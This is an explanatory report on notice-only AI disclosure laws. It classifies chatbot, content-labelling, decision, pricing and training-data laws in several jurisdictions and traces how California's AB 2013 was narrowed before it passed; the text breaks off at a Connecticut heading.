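# Notice-Only AI Laws: Why They Pass and What They Change

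## What a notice-only AI law is and how it is meant to work

A notice-only AI law requires companies to disclose information about the AI systems they build or use, but doesn't require them to change those systems or how they use them. Such a law might require a bank to tell customers that the agent in its chat window is software, an employer to tell applicants that a program scored their applications, or a developer, meaning a company that builds an AI system, to publish a summary of the data used to train it.

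Notice-only AI laws have become popular in American states. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, tracked 210 bills in 42 states and found lawmakers moving from broad frameworks towards narrower measures built on disclosure. Among laws aimed at particular uses of AI, notice to the individual had become the most common safeguard. The report compares this approach to "notice and choice", which American privacy policy has relied on since the 1970s: companies tell people what they do with their data, and each person decides whether to accept it. Consumer advocates object that this puts the work on the consumer. The report leaves open whether AI notices will do the same.

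### One test and three cases

A law is notice-only if a company could obey it in full without changing its AI system or how the system is used. This depends on what the law requires, not on how companies respond. For example, a company might dislike labelling its chatbot so much that it goes back to human staff, but the law is still notice-only because it would have let the company keep the chatbot.

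The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) forbid a business to use a chatbot in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business gives clear and conspicuous notice that it is not. One sentence on the screen is enough to lift the prohibition. The business can then keep the bot's human first name and chatty manner, and this law doesn't require it to correct any faults in the bot's advice. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a law firm's review, describes a duty like this as the common baseline across state chatbot laws.

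A 2026 Colorado act, whose duties begin in January 2027, covers lending, according to the compliance guide from GLACIS (2026). If software helps a lender refuse a loan, the lender must send the borrower a plain-language account of the decision and the software's part in it, as Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* explains. A letter satisfies that duty, but the borrower may also ask the lender to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the case, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the reviewer must have authority to override the decision, training for the review, the primary evidence, and information about the system's inputs and limitations. The reviewer also may not simply default to the software's output.

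A letter alone cannot provide all that. The lender has to find and train a reviewer, and some refusals may be reversed, so the law is not notice-only. It is a notice-plus law, one that adds a right or a procedure to the notice. It may still change little in practice, because the right to a review arises only after a refusal, only on request, and only so far as a review is "commercially reasonable". A lender could run the same model over ten thousand applications and reopen a few dozen.

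A substantive rule governs an AI system or its use. Illinois's ban on AI therapy, passed in 2025, is a clear example. As Gluck and colleagues describe it, the law bars licensed therapists from using AI for anything beyond defined "supplementary support" and prohibits anyone from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. A company whose whole product is an automated therapist cannot comply just by adding a label. It must either leave the state or bring in a professional and cut back what the software does.

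### The scale of rules

Between the sentence on the screen and the ban lie several other kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | What the company must do | Could it keep the same system in the same use? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the person that AI is at work | Yes |
| Notice-plus | Tell the person, and also explain, correct or review | The system, yes; the procedure around it has to change |
| Public report | Publish or file a description, such as a training-data summary | Yes |
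| Audit | Have someone test the system | Yes, unless the law sets a pass mark |
| Impact assessment | Study and write down the harm the system could do | Yes, unless the law requires action on the findings |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm, or face liability | Only if its present practice is already reasonable |
| Ban | Stop the use | No |

The order is rough, and the test does not track it perfectly. A training-data summary takes far more work than a chatbot label, but a law that requires only the summary is still notice-only, because a developer can publish it and go on training on the same data. Audits and impact assessments are harder to classify. If the law attaches no consequence to the results, an employer might complete an audit, learn that its hiring software rejects older applicants more often, and keep using it. But the employer has to investigate as well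 as disclose, and a regulator or a court may one day ask for the written findings.

Colorado's 2024 AI act required risk-management programmes, annual impact assessments and reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. GLACIS reports that the 2026 act dropped all three, and Brightmine describes the remaining requirements as primarily notice and disclosure.

### From the notice to the company's behaviour

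*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the fullest account of how a notice might change what a company does. It examines eighteen disclosure policies, including nutrition labels, corporate accounts and the hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants. An earlier brief, *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005), calls the mechanism a "virtuous chain of action and reaction". Readers learn something new and change what they do, and the company sees this and alters its product to protect its own position, without being ordered to. Any of these steps can fail.

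A notice-only law works only if it covers the company and the company complies. Coverage depends on politics. American nutrition labelling, for example, left out restaurants, although consumers spent about half their food budgets there. Compliance depends on enforcement, and Fung and colleagues reject the idea that disclosure saves the government from having to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists weak enforcement as one of three gaps between what AI disclosure laws are supposed to do and what they do.

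Next, people have to see the notice while it can still affect their decision. The Los Angeles restaurant grade hangs at the door, where diners are choosing where to eat. A chatbot label can appear in the conversation itself, so users are likely to see it in time. But few job applicants are likely to notice a line about screening software on the ninth page of a job portal's terms.

People can see a notice without understanding it. American employers have had to give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals since the 1980s, and *Full Disclosure* cites a study in which workers understood only about 60 per cent of what the sheets contained. "You are talking to an AI" is easier to read than a chemical data sheet, but it is less clear what the reader should conclude from it.

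The reader of a notice also needs alternatives. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant, and a chemical label does little for a worker who can neither change jobs nor persuade the manager to change chemicals. Shen and colleagues see the same problem with training data. Most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who objects may find no good product trained any other way.

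Finally, enough readers have to act for the company to notice, and it has to interpret their behaviour correctly. A cereal maker that loses sales because its cereal is high in sugar may blame a competitor's advertising. The change must also go in the right direction. Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. Shoppers who read the label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat have responded to the policy without serving its aim of reducing heart disease. Of eight policies they examined closely, they judged three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective, and the best ones had become part of the routines of both readers and companies. This pattern is suggestive, but it isn't an independent test, because they based the grades on their own reading of other people's studies and also devised the theory that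 the grades support.

AI notices do not help people compare AI products, a handicap that the chain does not show. The policies in the book mostly supply facts that let people compare products, such as how often different cars roll over. A chatbot label gives the same fact for a careful product and a careless one, so it can help a customer choose between a machine and a person, but not between two machines.

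### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a state requires employers to tell applicants when software scores their applications, and 100,000 people a year apply for jobs where this happens.

- Employers who receive 60 per cent of these applications fall under the law and post the notice.
- Half of the applicants to those employers see it.
- Of those who see it, 60 per cent understand that a program may reject them before any person reads their application.
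- Of those who understand, 40 per cent could apply for a comparable job without such software.
- Of those who have that alternative, a quarter take it.

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.018

So 1,800 applicants in 100,000 change what they do, even though no single share is absurdly low. Each share is measured only among the people who completed the previous step, so multiplying them is valid even if the same people tend to notice, understand and have options.

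A complying employer with 2,000 applicants a year loses 60 of them, or 3 per cent, and would struggle to tell that loss from the effect of a rival's pay rise. If every applicant saw the notice, the loss would double to 120. Raising one of the five shares increases the loss only in proportion, so a better-designed label cannot make a law effective if its readers have no alternative. If all five shares were 80 per cent, about a third of applicants would act, and any employer would notice.

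A notice can still have more effect than this arithmetic suggests. A company with thin margins may react to a 3 per cent loss, and some managers act before any loss occurs. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, report that when the government required chemical companies to disclose toxic pollution, some cut it before the public or the press had responded. A few executives told researchers that signing the pollution report had made them consider the total for the first time. Neither effect requires anyone to read the disclosure, but both require it to contain something awkward, such as a number that a manager would rather not sign. A chatbot label contains no such number, and it can hardly embarrass a company once every competitor shows one.

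### Journalists, rivals, regulators and plaintiffs

Disclosure can also work through people who read the information as part of their job. Mortgage lending is the best example. Since 1975, American banks have had to disclose data on their home loans, which now include the race, gender and income level of borrowers. Fung and colleagues count this law among their three highly effective policies because community groups and federal regulators use the data. By the arithmetic above, the law should have failed, since few borrowers look at the figures when they choose a lender. A 2005 brief by Fung and colleagues explains that, under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators can weigh a bank's lending record when it asks for permission to merge. This puts pressure on the bank even if it loses no customers.

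Competitors have their own reasons to read disclosures. Federal law gives American consumers no right to sue over a misleading food label, but it does give competitors one. Shen and colleagues recall that the juice maker POM Wonderful used it to sue Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink. Even a bare notice may help individual plaintiffs, because an applicant who suspects discrimination cannot easily complain about software she does not know exists. Gluck and colleagues report that consumer and labour advocates make this argument for AI notices, saying that visibility lets people use the rights they already have under civil rights, consumer protection and privacy law.

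Relying on intermediaries also causes problems. Journalists given factory pollution figures in pounds wrote headlines about the "worst" polluters, although a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another, and some companies then focused on reducing the pounds they reported rather than the danger. Advocacy groups may want something different from the people they speak for. Intermediaries also need information detailed enough for an expert to use. Shen and colleagues argue that full disclosures about training data would only overwhelm ordinary customers, and that lawmakers should write these rules for journalists, academics, non-profits and litigants. California's training-data law requires only high-level summaries, which are of little use to such readers. More detail would help them, but it would also help anyone with a copyright claim against the developer, so developers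 have good reason to stay vague.

### Where disclosure fits, and what remains to be settled

In *Transparency Policies* (2007), Fung, Graham and colleagues, who worked out this chain, list six conditions under which disclosure works best. The missing information must be a real cause of the problem, people must agree on how to measure it, and someone must be able to explain it simply. Readers must have the will and the means to choose better, and companies must be able to improve. Finally, it must be acceptable that some people end up protected and others do not. This last condition matters most for the choice between a notice and a ban. Congress could have required labels showing the lead content of petrol and left the choice to drivers. It banned leaded petrol instead, because lead can damage children's brains and labels would have left some neighbourhoods breathing more of it than others.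 The same reasoning could apply to AI therapy, where a label protects only the patients who read it and can get other care.

They also conclude that disclosure should complement other rules, not replace them. The letter grade in a Los Angeles restaurant window is based on a health inspector's visit to the kitchen, while Maine's chatbot label involves no inspection.

The case for notice-only AI laws depends on three questions. The first is whether the laws change what companies deploy, either because readers respond to the notices or because managers act before readers do. The second is whether they give regulators facts and powers that they would otherwise lack. The third is whether they make stronger rules easier to pass later, or take the place of those rules because the legislature considers the subject dealt with.

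## The notice-only AI laws now in force

Legislators have written notice duties for chatbots, content made with AI, decisions and prices that software shapes, and AI models. As of December 2026, such duties bind companies in the European Union, China, South Korea, India and many American states. Between 2023 and 2025, 14 states enacted 27 AI laws affecting private companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*.

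Many of these laws combine a notice with something stronger. The last column of the table shows which laws pass the notice-only test.

| Law | In force since | What the company must disclose | Penalty and enforcer | Notice-only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law (2018) | 1 July 2019 | That a bot is a bot, if the aim is to deceive people into a purchase or a vote | No penalty of its own; general unfair-competition law | Yes |
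| Utah AI disclosure law (2024) | 1 May 2024 | That the customer is dealing with AI, if the customer asks; licensed professionals must say so at the start of high-risk exchanges | Up to $2,500 a violation; Division of Consumer Protection | Yes |
| Maine chatbot law (2025) | 24 September 2025 | That a chatbot which could pass for human is not human | Unfair Trade Practices Act; attorney general | Yes |
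| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | That a person is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; national authorities and the EU's AI Office | Yes |
| Companion-chatbot laws of New York and California | 5 November 2025; 1 January 2026 | That the companion is not human, at regular intervals | Attorney general in New York; lawsuits by users in California | No: they require self-harm protocols |
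| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | A machine-readable mark in AI-made content | As for Article 50(1) | Borderline |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Deepfakes, and unreviewed AI text on public matters | As for Article 50(1) | Yes |
| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | 2 August 2026 | A hidden mark in AI images, video and audio, and the option of a visible one | $5,000 a violation per day; attorney general and local government lawyers | Borderline |
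| New York synthetic-performer law | 9 June 2026 | That a performer in an advertisement is AI-made | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation | Yes |
| Florida political-ad law | 1 July 2024 | That generative AI helped to make a deceptive ad | Criminal and civil penalties; Florida Elections Commission | Yes |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on AI-made content | Existing internet laws; Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | No: platforms must check uploads |
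| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | That a service uses AI, and that content is AI-made | Up to 30 million won; science ministry | No: the notices belong to a wider law |
| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Labels on AI-made media | Platforms risk losing immunity for users' posts | No: they require fast removal |
| Illinois employment law (HB 3773) | 1 January 2026 | That the employer uses AI in hiring and other staff decisions | Department of Human Rights and the courts | No: it bans discriminatory use |
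| New York algorithmic-pricing law | 10 November 2025 | That an algorithm set the price using personal data | Up to $1,000 a violation; attorney general | Yes |
| California training-data law (AB 2013) | 1 January 2026 | A summary of the training data | No penalty of its own | Yes |
| California frontier-model law (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | A safety framework and reports on new models | Up to $1 million a violation; attorney general | Borderline |
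| New York RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 | A safety framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; attorney general | Borderline |

### Chatbots

The general chatbot laws of California, Utah, Maine and the EU require much the same notice, but in different situations. A hypothetical hotel chain has a booking bot called Anna that writes like a person, describes the rooms accurately and never mentions AI.

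California's law probably allows this. It took effect on 1 July 2019, and *I Am Robot*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, calls it the first of its kind in the country. The law (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*) applies to someone who uses a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation, and does so to sell something or influence a vote. A prosecutor would have to prove deception about both identity and content, and Anna's descriptions are true. A company is not liable under this section if its bot clearly discloses that it is a bot, whatever the company's intentions.

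The law also names no enforcer and sets no fine, so prosecutors have to rely on California's general statute against unfair competition. The version of a 2025 bill described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) would have given the attorney general and local prosecutors express authority to enforce the law, with civil penalties. It would also have dropped the intent requirement and made anyone using a bot that could pass for human identify it at first contact. The bill passed the Assembly, but a committee held it on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

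In Utah, a business would have to disclose the bot only if a guest asked. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a "clear and unambiguous request", so "Am I talking to a person?" would surely count, while a comment on how fast Anna types would not. Licensed professionals must disclose the AI at the start if it collects sensitive data, such as health or financial records, or gives advice that someone might rely on for a major personal decision. The 2025 text narrowed the Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which required upfront disclosure whenever a professional used generative AI to serve a client.

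Utah protects a company from enforcement if its AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the conversation. A company that does this avoids all uncertainty about what counts as a request. The state also bars companies from using the defence that the AI, not the company, made a misleading statement. That clause assigns responsibility for an existing offence, and a company whose bot already complies with consumer law can obey it without changing the bot. The Utah law therefore still passes the test.

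Maine's law would apply to Anna if a reasonable guest could take it for a person. It requires no proof of bad intent, and it applies even if the guest asks nothing. A breach violates the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act, under which courts can impose up to $10,000 for an intentional violation. In March 2026, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorted enacted chatbot laws by their provisions. Of the six laws in its grid, only Maine's required a notice and nothing else.

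The EU's rule is the broadest. Under the European Commission's official text, *Article 50*, developers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. The only general exception is for cases where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Under the Commission's guidance, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies should read that exception narrowly, and the duty applies only to systems that hold a real two-way exchange. A program that only collects data from a form is not covered.

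The EU places this duty on the "provider", meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If the hotel chain had bought Anna as a finished product, the software company would be responsible for the missing notice under EU law, but the hotel chain would be responsible in Utah and Maine. One clear label that stays on screen throughout the chat would satisfy all four laws, so a company with customers in all these places has little reason to work out which trigger applies.

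National authorities enforce most of Article 50. But according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office, a body within the Commission, has sole authority when the same company develops both the model and the system built on it, with some exceptions. That would include the best-known assistants, because OpenAI and Google build both. A small firm that runs a chatbot on someone else's model would normally answer to its national authority.

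Laws on companion chatbots, which can keep up a personal relationship with a user over many conversations, require more than a notice. New York requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and regularly remind them that they are talking to AI. California also requires crisis protocols and adds protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). An operator whose bot continued a conversation about self-harm as if nothing had happened would break these laws no matter how often the bot disclosed that it was AI.

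More such laws take effect in 2027. *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), a midyear review by the law firm Alston & Bird, lists Washington, Oregon and Connecticut for 1 January and Georgia, Iowa and Idaho for 1 July. Oregon will let users sue for $1,000 per violation. These laws generally exempt customer-service bots, the kind Utah and Maine meant to cover, so a state could have both sorts of law with little overlap.

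Utah's separate law on mental-health chatbots does more than require notice. The clause in Counsel Stack's *Disclosure requirements* (2026) requires the bot to disclose that it is AI and not a human, but Gluck and Fryc's grid shows that the act also restricts advertising. A supplier that funds its bot through targeted ads may therefore have to change its business.

### Content made with AI

Article 50 requires developers to put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate. Deployers must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, meaning AI-made content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission explains that deployers can't rely on the developer's hidden mark, because people must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools.

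These duties have wide exceptions. Someone who makes deepfakes for fun and posts them on social media doesn't have to label them, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. An obviously satirical or artistic work needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil it. Developers don't have to mark source code or very short strings of text.

Deployers must visibly label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, the text is exempt if someone has reviewed its substance, not just run a spell-checker, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A news site can therefore either label its articles or pay an editor to check them. In California, clinics' AI-written messages to patients similarly need a disclaimer unless a licensed health-care provider has read them, according to the California Assembly Committee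 on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Both rules pass the notice-only test because the company can always choose the label. Still, a company that dislikes the label might change its practices by adding human review to avoid it.

The duty to add machine-readable marks falls between a notice and a substantive rule, though closer to a notice. A developer can tag a finished image without touching the model. But a tag on plain text would not survive copying and pasting, so a lasting mark has to be in the choice of words, and the developer must change how the system picks them. Article 50(2) also requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. This sets a standard for how well the technology works, which an on-screen notice does not have to meet. However, the developer can still generate any image it could before, for any customer and any lawful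 purpose.

Such duties might still matter because of commercial interests. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Watermarking* that developers may expect labels to discourage use of their tools, and that OpenAI reportedly left watermarks out of ChatGPT in 2024 partly for that reason. They examined 43 American and EU legislative texts on labelling AI content, from January 2022 to the start of January 2025, of which only seven had become law. Basic terms differed between texts. Six bills did not define AI, and one that did covered only deceptive media.

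The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, gave developers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were already on the market on 2 August. No other part of Article 50 was delayed (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). On 2 December, *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, reported that the marking duty had taken effect that day. All of Article 50 is now in force, although nobody has to go back and label content made before 2 August.

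The Commission has also approved a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. Companies that sign the code can use it to show compliance, while others must do so another way and may receive more requests for information.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers systems that generate images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users. Their developers must embed a hidden mark that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and must give users the option of adding a visible label. They must also provide a free tool that lets anyone check whether the company's system made a file. This requirement goes beyond simple notice, because a developer without a detection tool has to build one. Developers must also revoke the licence of a customer who disables the marks. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026.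 The Future of Privacy Forum lists further provisions for 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028, including a requirement that large online platforms show users the origin data a file carries.

In spring 2026, Washington enacted HB 1170, whose title is about informing users when AI has developed or modified content. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists it among that spring's new laws, along with a Utah act on standards for recording where digital content comes from.

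New York's synthetic-performer law covers a much smaller group of companies. An advertiser that knows a person in its commercial was created by AI must conspicuously disclose it. The law is notice-only because the advertiser can still use the artificial actor instead of hiring a human. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is small compared with the budget of a national campaign.

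More than half of American states regulate deceptive AI content in election campaigns, most of them by requiring a label. Florida's law covers ads that use generative AI to show a real person doing something that did not happen, if the makers intend to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. These ads must state that they were made with the help of generative AI. A campaign could fabricate a rival's confession and still comply by including the statement. Texas and Minnesota have substantive rules that prohibit some deceptive deepfakes in the weeks before an election.

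China's labelling measures apply to developers, platforms and users. Services that generate content must add visible labels and embed hidden ones in file metadata. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and tell viewers whether content is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected to be. A user may ask the service for a file without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Services that generate content could meet most of their duties by adding labels, but the measures as a whole require more than notice because platforms have to build systems to inspect what other people post.

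South Korea's notice requirements are part of its AI Basic Act, which also imposes safety and risk-management duties. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or "high-impact" AI, meaning AI used in areas such as health care and lending. They must also label generated content and put a clear notice on deepfakes. Companies that fail to give the advance notice can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The duties took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so companies have faced almost no financial risk.

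India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it prominently and embed identifying data. Large social networks must ask users whether their uploads are AI-made and use technical measures to check the answers. Labelling alone does not satisfy the amendments, which also cut to three hours the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after an official order.

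### Decisions and prices

Illinois has two laws on AI in hiring, and both require more than notice. Under the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, a notice-plus law in force since 2020, employers that use AI to analyse video interviews must tell applicants, explain how the AI works, obtain consent and delete videos on request.

Illinois's more recent law, HB 3773, took effect on 1 January 2026 and amended the state's Human Rights Act. Employers must give notice when they use AI in decisions on recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The law also forbids them to use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whether or not they intended it. An employer that gives proper notice of its screening software could therefore still face a discrimination claim if the software rejects Black applicants at a higher rate without good reason.

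A law like this can't show what notice achieves alone, because any change in employers' behaviour might come from the ban. The same problem applies to New York City's hiring-tool law, which adds an annual bias audit, and to Colorado's 2026 act, which adds corrections and human review from January 2027. California's privacy regulations go further than either, according to Alston & Bird. A business must assess the privacy risks before it uses automated software for a significant decision, and must respond within 15 days when someone opts out.

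The EU's substantive rules for this kind of software are not yet in force. The AI Act classifies systems used in employment, education and several other fields as "high-risk" and sets requirements for their developers, including on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys. Legislators delayed only the expensive part of the Act, so its notice duties took effect almost on time. A recruiter in Europe must therefore already label any deepfake in its advertising, while the developer of its screening software has another year before the Act's requirements for that software apply.

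Article 50(3), now in force, requires a deployer that uses AI to infer people's emotions, or to sort them into categories from biometric data, to tell them that the system is operating. According to the European Commission, this provision doesn't require the deployer to reveal the system's purpose. A shop's visitors might learn that a camera is reading their faces for emotion, but not whether the shop uses it to improve displays or to decide whom to follow. Data-protection law may require more disclosure.

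New York's algorithmic-pricing law is a clear example of a notice-only law. A business that uses an algorithm to set a price from a consumer's personal data must display this sentence beside the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The legislature chose the wording, so companies can't soften it. But shoppers can't learn from it whether they are paying more or less than other people, or which data affected the price. Alston & Bird points out that consumers also have no right to opt out.

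Since 1 October 2026, Maryland has prohibited food retailers and third-party delivery services from setting dynamic prices based on consumers' personal data, rather than only requiring notice. A grocery chain with stores in both states could keep personalised prices in New York by posting the required sentence, but would have to abandon them in Maryland. A New York bill that would have banned the practice in food and drug shops failed in 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

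Since September 2025, Texas has required health-care providers to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. Patients can then ask whether a doctor agrees with the software, which the notice does not cover.

### Public reports

California's training-data law, AB 2013, applies to developers that offer generative AI to people in the state. Each must post a summary of the data used to train its system on its website. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022. The statute lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (a general range is enough), whether the data contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

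Like the bot law, this one is notice-only and has no penalty of its own. The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. The Commission has written a template for these summaries, so readers can at least compare one developer with another.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. According to Alston & Bird, both cover "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using at least 10^26 computing operations. SB 53 requires these developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce those risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The RAISE Act has much the same requirements.

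SB 53 goes further than a notice-only law because a developer must implement and comply with the framework it publishes. If a company promised not to release a model that gives substantial help with building biological weapons until specified safeguards were in place, then released it without them, the attorney general could seek a penalty. A rival that promised only to consider appropriate safeguards would face much less risk of a penalty, because the state sets no minimum for what a framework must achieve.

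SB 53 fails a strict reading of the test, since a developer can't satisfy the duty to follow its framework just by disclosing information. In practice, a developer could come close to satisfying it by writing a framework that describes what it already does. SB 53 is therefore a borderline case, stronger than a training-data summary requirement but weaker than a safety standard. Evidence about its effects shouldn't count for or against ordinary notices, because an enforceable promise gives a company a reason to act that a chatbot label doesn't.

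Sources disagree on when the RAISE Act takes effect. Alston & Bird give 19 March 2026, while the Future of Privacy Forum gives 1 January 2027 and links that date to A 9449. Steptoe lists A 9449 as a separate measure on the same subject as the original act, and Orrick reports that the legislature passed amendments in spring 2026. The later date probably replaced the earlier one, in which case the act is not yet in force. Steptoe also lists a newly enacted Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in the same group.

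### Bills that have not become law

Notice-only bills are easier to draft than bans, but many still fail. Steptoe's list, which covers five states through 3 August 2026, includes two unsuccessful Illinois bills that would have required businesses to disclose customer-service chatbots, and a similar one in Massachusetts. Another Illinois bill would have added the option of speaking to a person during business hours. New York legislators did not pass proposals to require AI disclosures on book covers and to make search engines label AI-generated results.

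Congress has not enacted a general AI notice law. The only federal law in the Future of Privacy Forum's count, the Take It Down Act, requires platforms to provide a process for removing intimate images published without consent. It is a substantive rule because the victim gives the notice and the platform has to act on it.

Two pending bills would combine disclosure with stronger duties. The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously on 30 April 2026, would require chatbots to disclose regularly that they are not human. It would also require age checks and bar people under 18 from using AI companions. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a notice-plus proposal introduced in 2025, would require call centres to disclose their use of AI and to transfer callers to a person on request. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on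 3 January 2027.

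## How AI bills are narrowed to notice before they pass

Legislators narrow AI bills in two ways. They can remove the duties that would change an AI system and keep the duty to disclose it, as Connecticut's senators did to SB 2 in 2025, though the bill still failed. They can also reduce the disclosure required. California's training-data law, AB 2013, required only disclosure from the start, but it required much less by the time it passed in 2024, with no votes against it in the final round.

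### California's training-data bill

Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin introduced AB 2013 on 31 January 2024. Its original text, in LegiScan's *AB 2013* (2024), covered almost any AI system, including software that makes predictions or decisions. It would have required developers to publish "a description of each dataset", including its source or owner, the categories of data in it, and whether they had bought or licensed it.

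Irwin first made the bill more demanding. Amendments of 22 April added requirements to disclose the number of data points, sample values, any cleaning of the data, and whether the data included copyrighted or personal material. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, took the position "oppose unless amended", which was partly an offer to end the opposition in return for specific changes. The coalition wanted legislators to limit the bill to high-risk AI, tighten the definition of "developer", exempt systems already in use, and rule out private lawsuits. It also warned about trade secrets.

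Committee staff resisted most of these requests in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis for the hearing on 30 April. They called the definition of "developer" broad but not vague, and they saw no clear reason for a general exemption for existing products or for a ban on private lawsuits. But they accepted that a competitor might combine the separate descriptions and work out what a developer had trained on, so they proposed replacing "a description of each dataset" with "a high-level summary of the datasets". This would let a developer cover all its datasets in one summary. The committee approved the amended bill 8–1.

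The Senate cut the bill further. CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) collects every version, so readers can compare Irwin's April text with the law.

| | Text of 22 April 2024 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Almost any AI system | Generative AI released since 1 January 2022 |
| Form | A description of each dataset | A high-level summary of the datasets |
| Size | The number of data points | A general range is enough |
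| Contents | A definition of each category, with sample values | A description of the types of data points |
| Cleaning | A description of what the developer did | Whether the developer did any, and why |
| Dates of use | First and last | First |
| Merged datasets | Full disclosure for each original dataset | No separate duty |

The restriction to generative AI came late, on 19 August. The June version covered a program that scores job applicants, but the August version covered such a program only if it could also generate content such as text or images.

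In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), a coalition including the trade group TechNet asked for a different limit. It wanted the bill to cover only high-risk AI, arguing that disclosures about low-risk AI would burden businesses for little public benefit. Hiring software is a standard example of high-risk AI, so that version would probably still have covered the systems that the August amendment removed.

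The amendment still seems to have reduced the opposition. Eleven business groups were listed as opponents in June. On 20 August, a day after the change, only Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) remained. Five of the eight groups no longer listed represented insurers, banks or land-title companies, which are more likely to use predictive software than to build image generators. The lists don't include the groups' reasons, so the link is an inference from the timing and the membership. The Senate then passed the bill 38–0, and the Assembly, which had voted 56–8 in May, approved the Senate's changes 75–0.

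The California Labor Federation supported the bill because AI systems influence who gets hired and how employers rate their staff. Senate staff reprinted its argument on 20 August, including its reference to systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". By then the bill no longer covered most of those systems, but the federation was still listed as a supporter.

### The groups that wanted notice for its own sake

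The federation and several consumer and privacy groups believed that people have a right to disclosure whether or not it changes any company's behaviour. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, called the details "basic and minimal information that the public is entitled to". The Concept Art Association wanted to know where AI companies were getting people's data. A founder of the Transparency Coalition told senators that people knew more about the contents of a pack of gum than about AI models, according to the coalition's *California’s Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*.

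Oakland Privacy also warned that, while technical documents would do for engineers, legislators would probably have to prescribe a format for disclosures meant for the public. The final law lists topics but prescribes no format. The Labor Federation had hoped that people would be able to find out whether their own information was in a dataset. The law requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include personal information, but not whose.

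Irwin gave a more commercial reason, arguing that consumer confidence in AI had not kept pace with its adoption and that customers could use the summaries to compare competing products or work around a product's weaknesses. A general summary serves that purpose poorly, since two developers that use public web data, licensed data and synthetic data could publish almost the same text.

### Connecticut's SB 2

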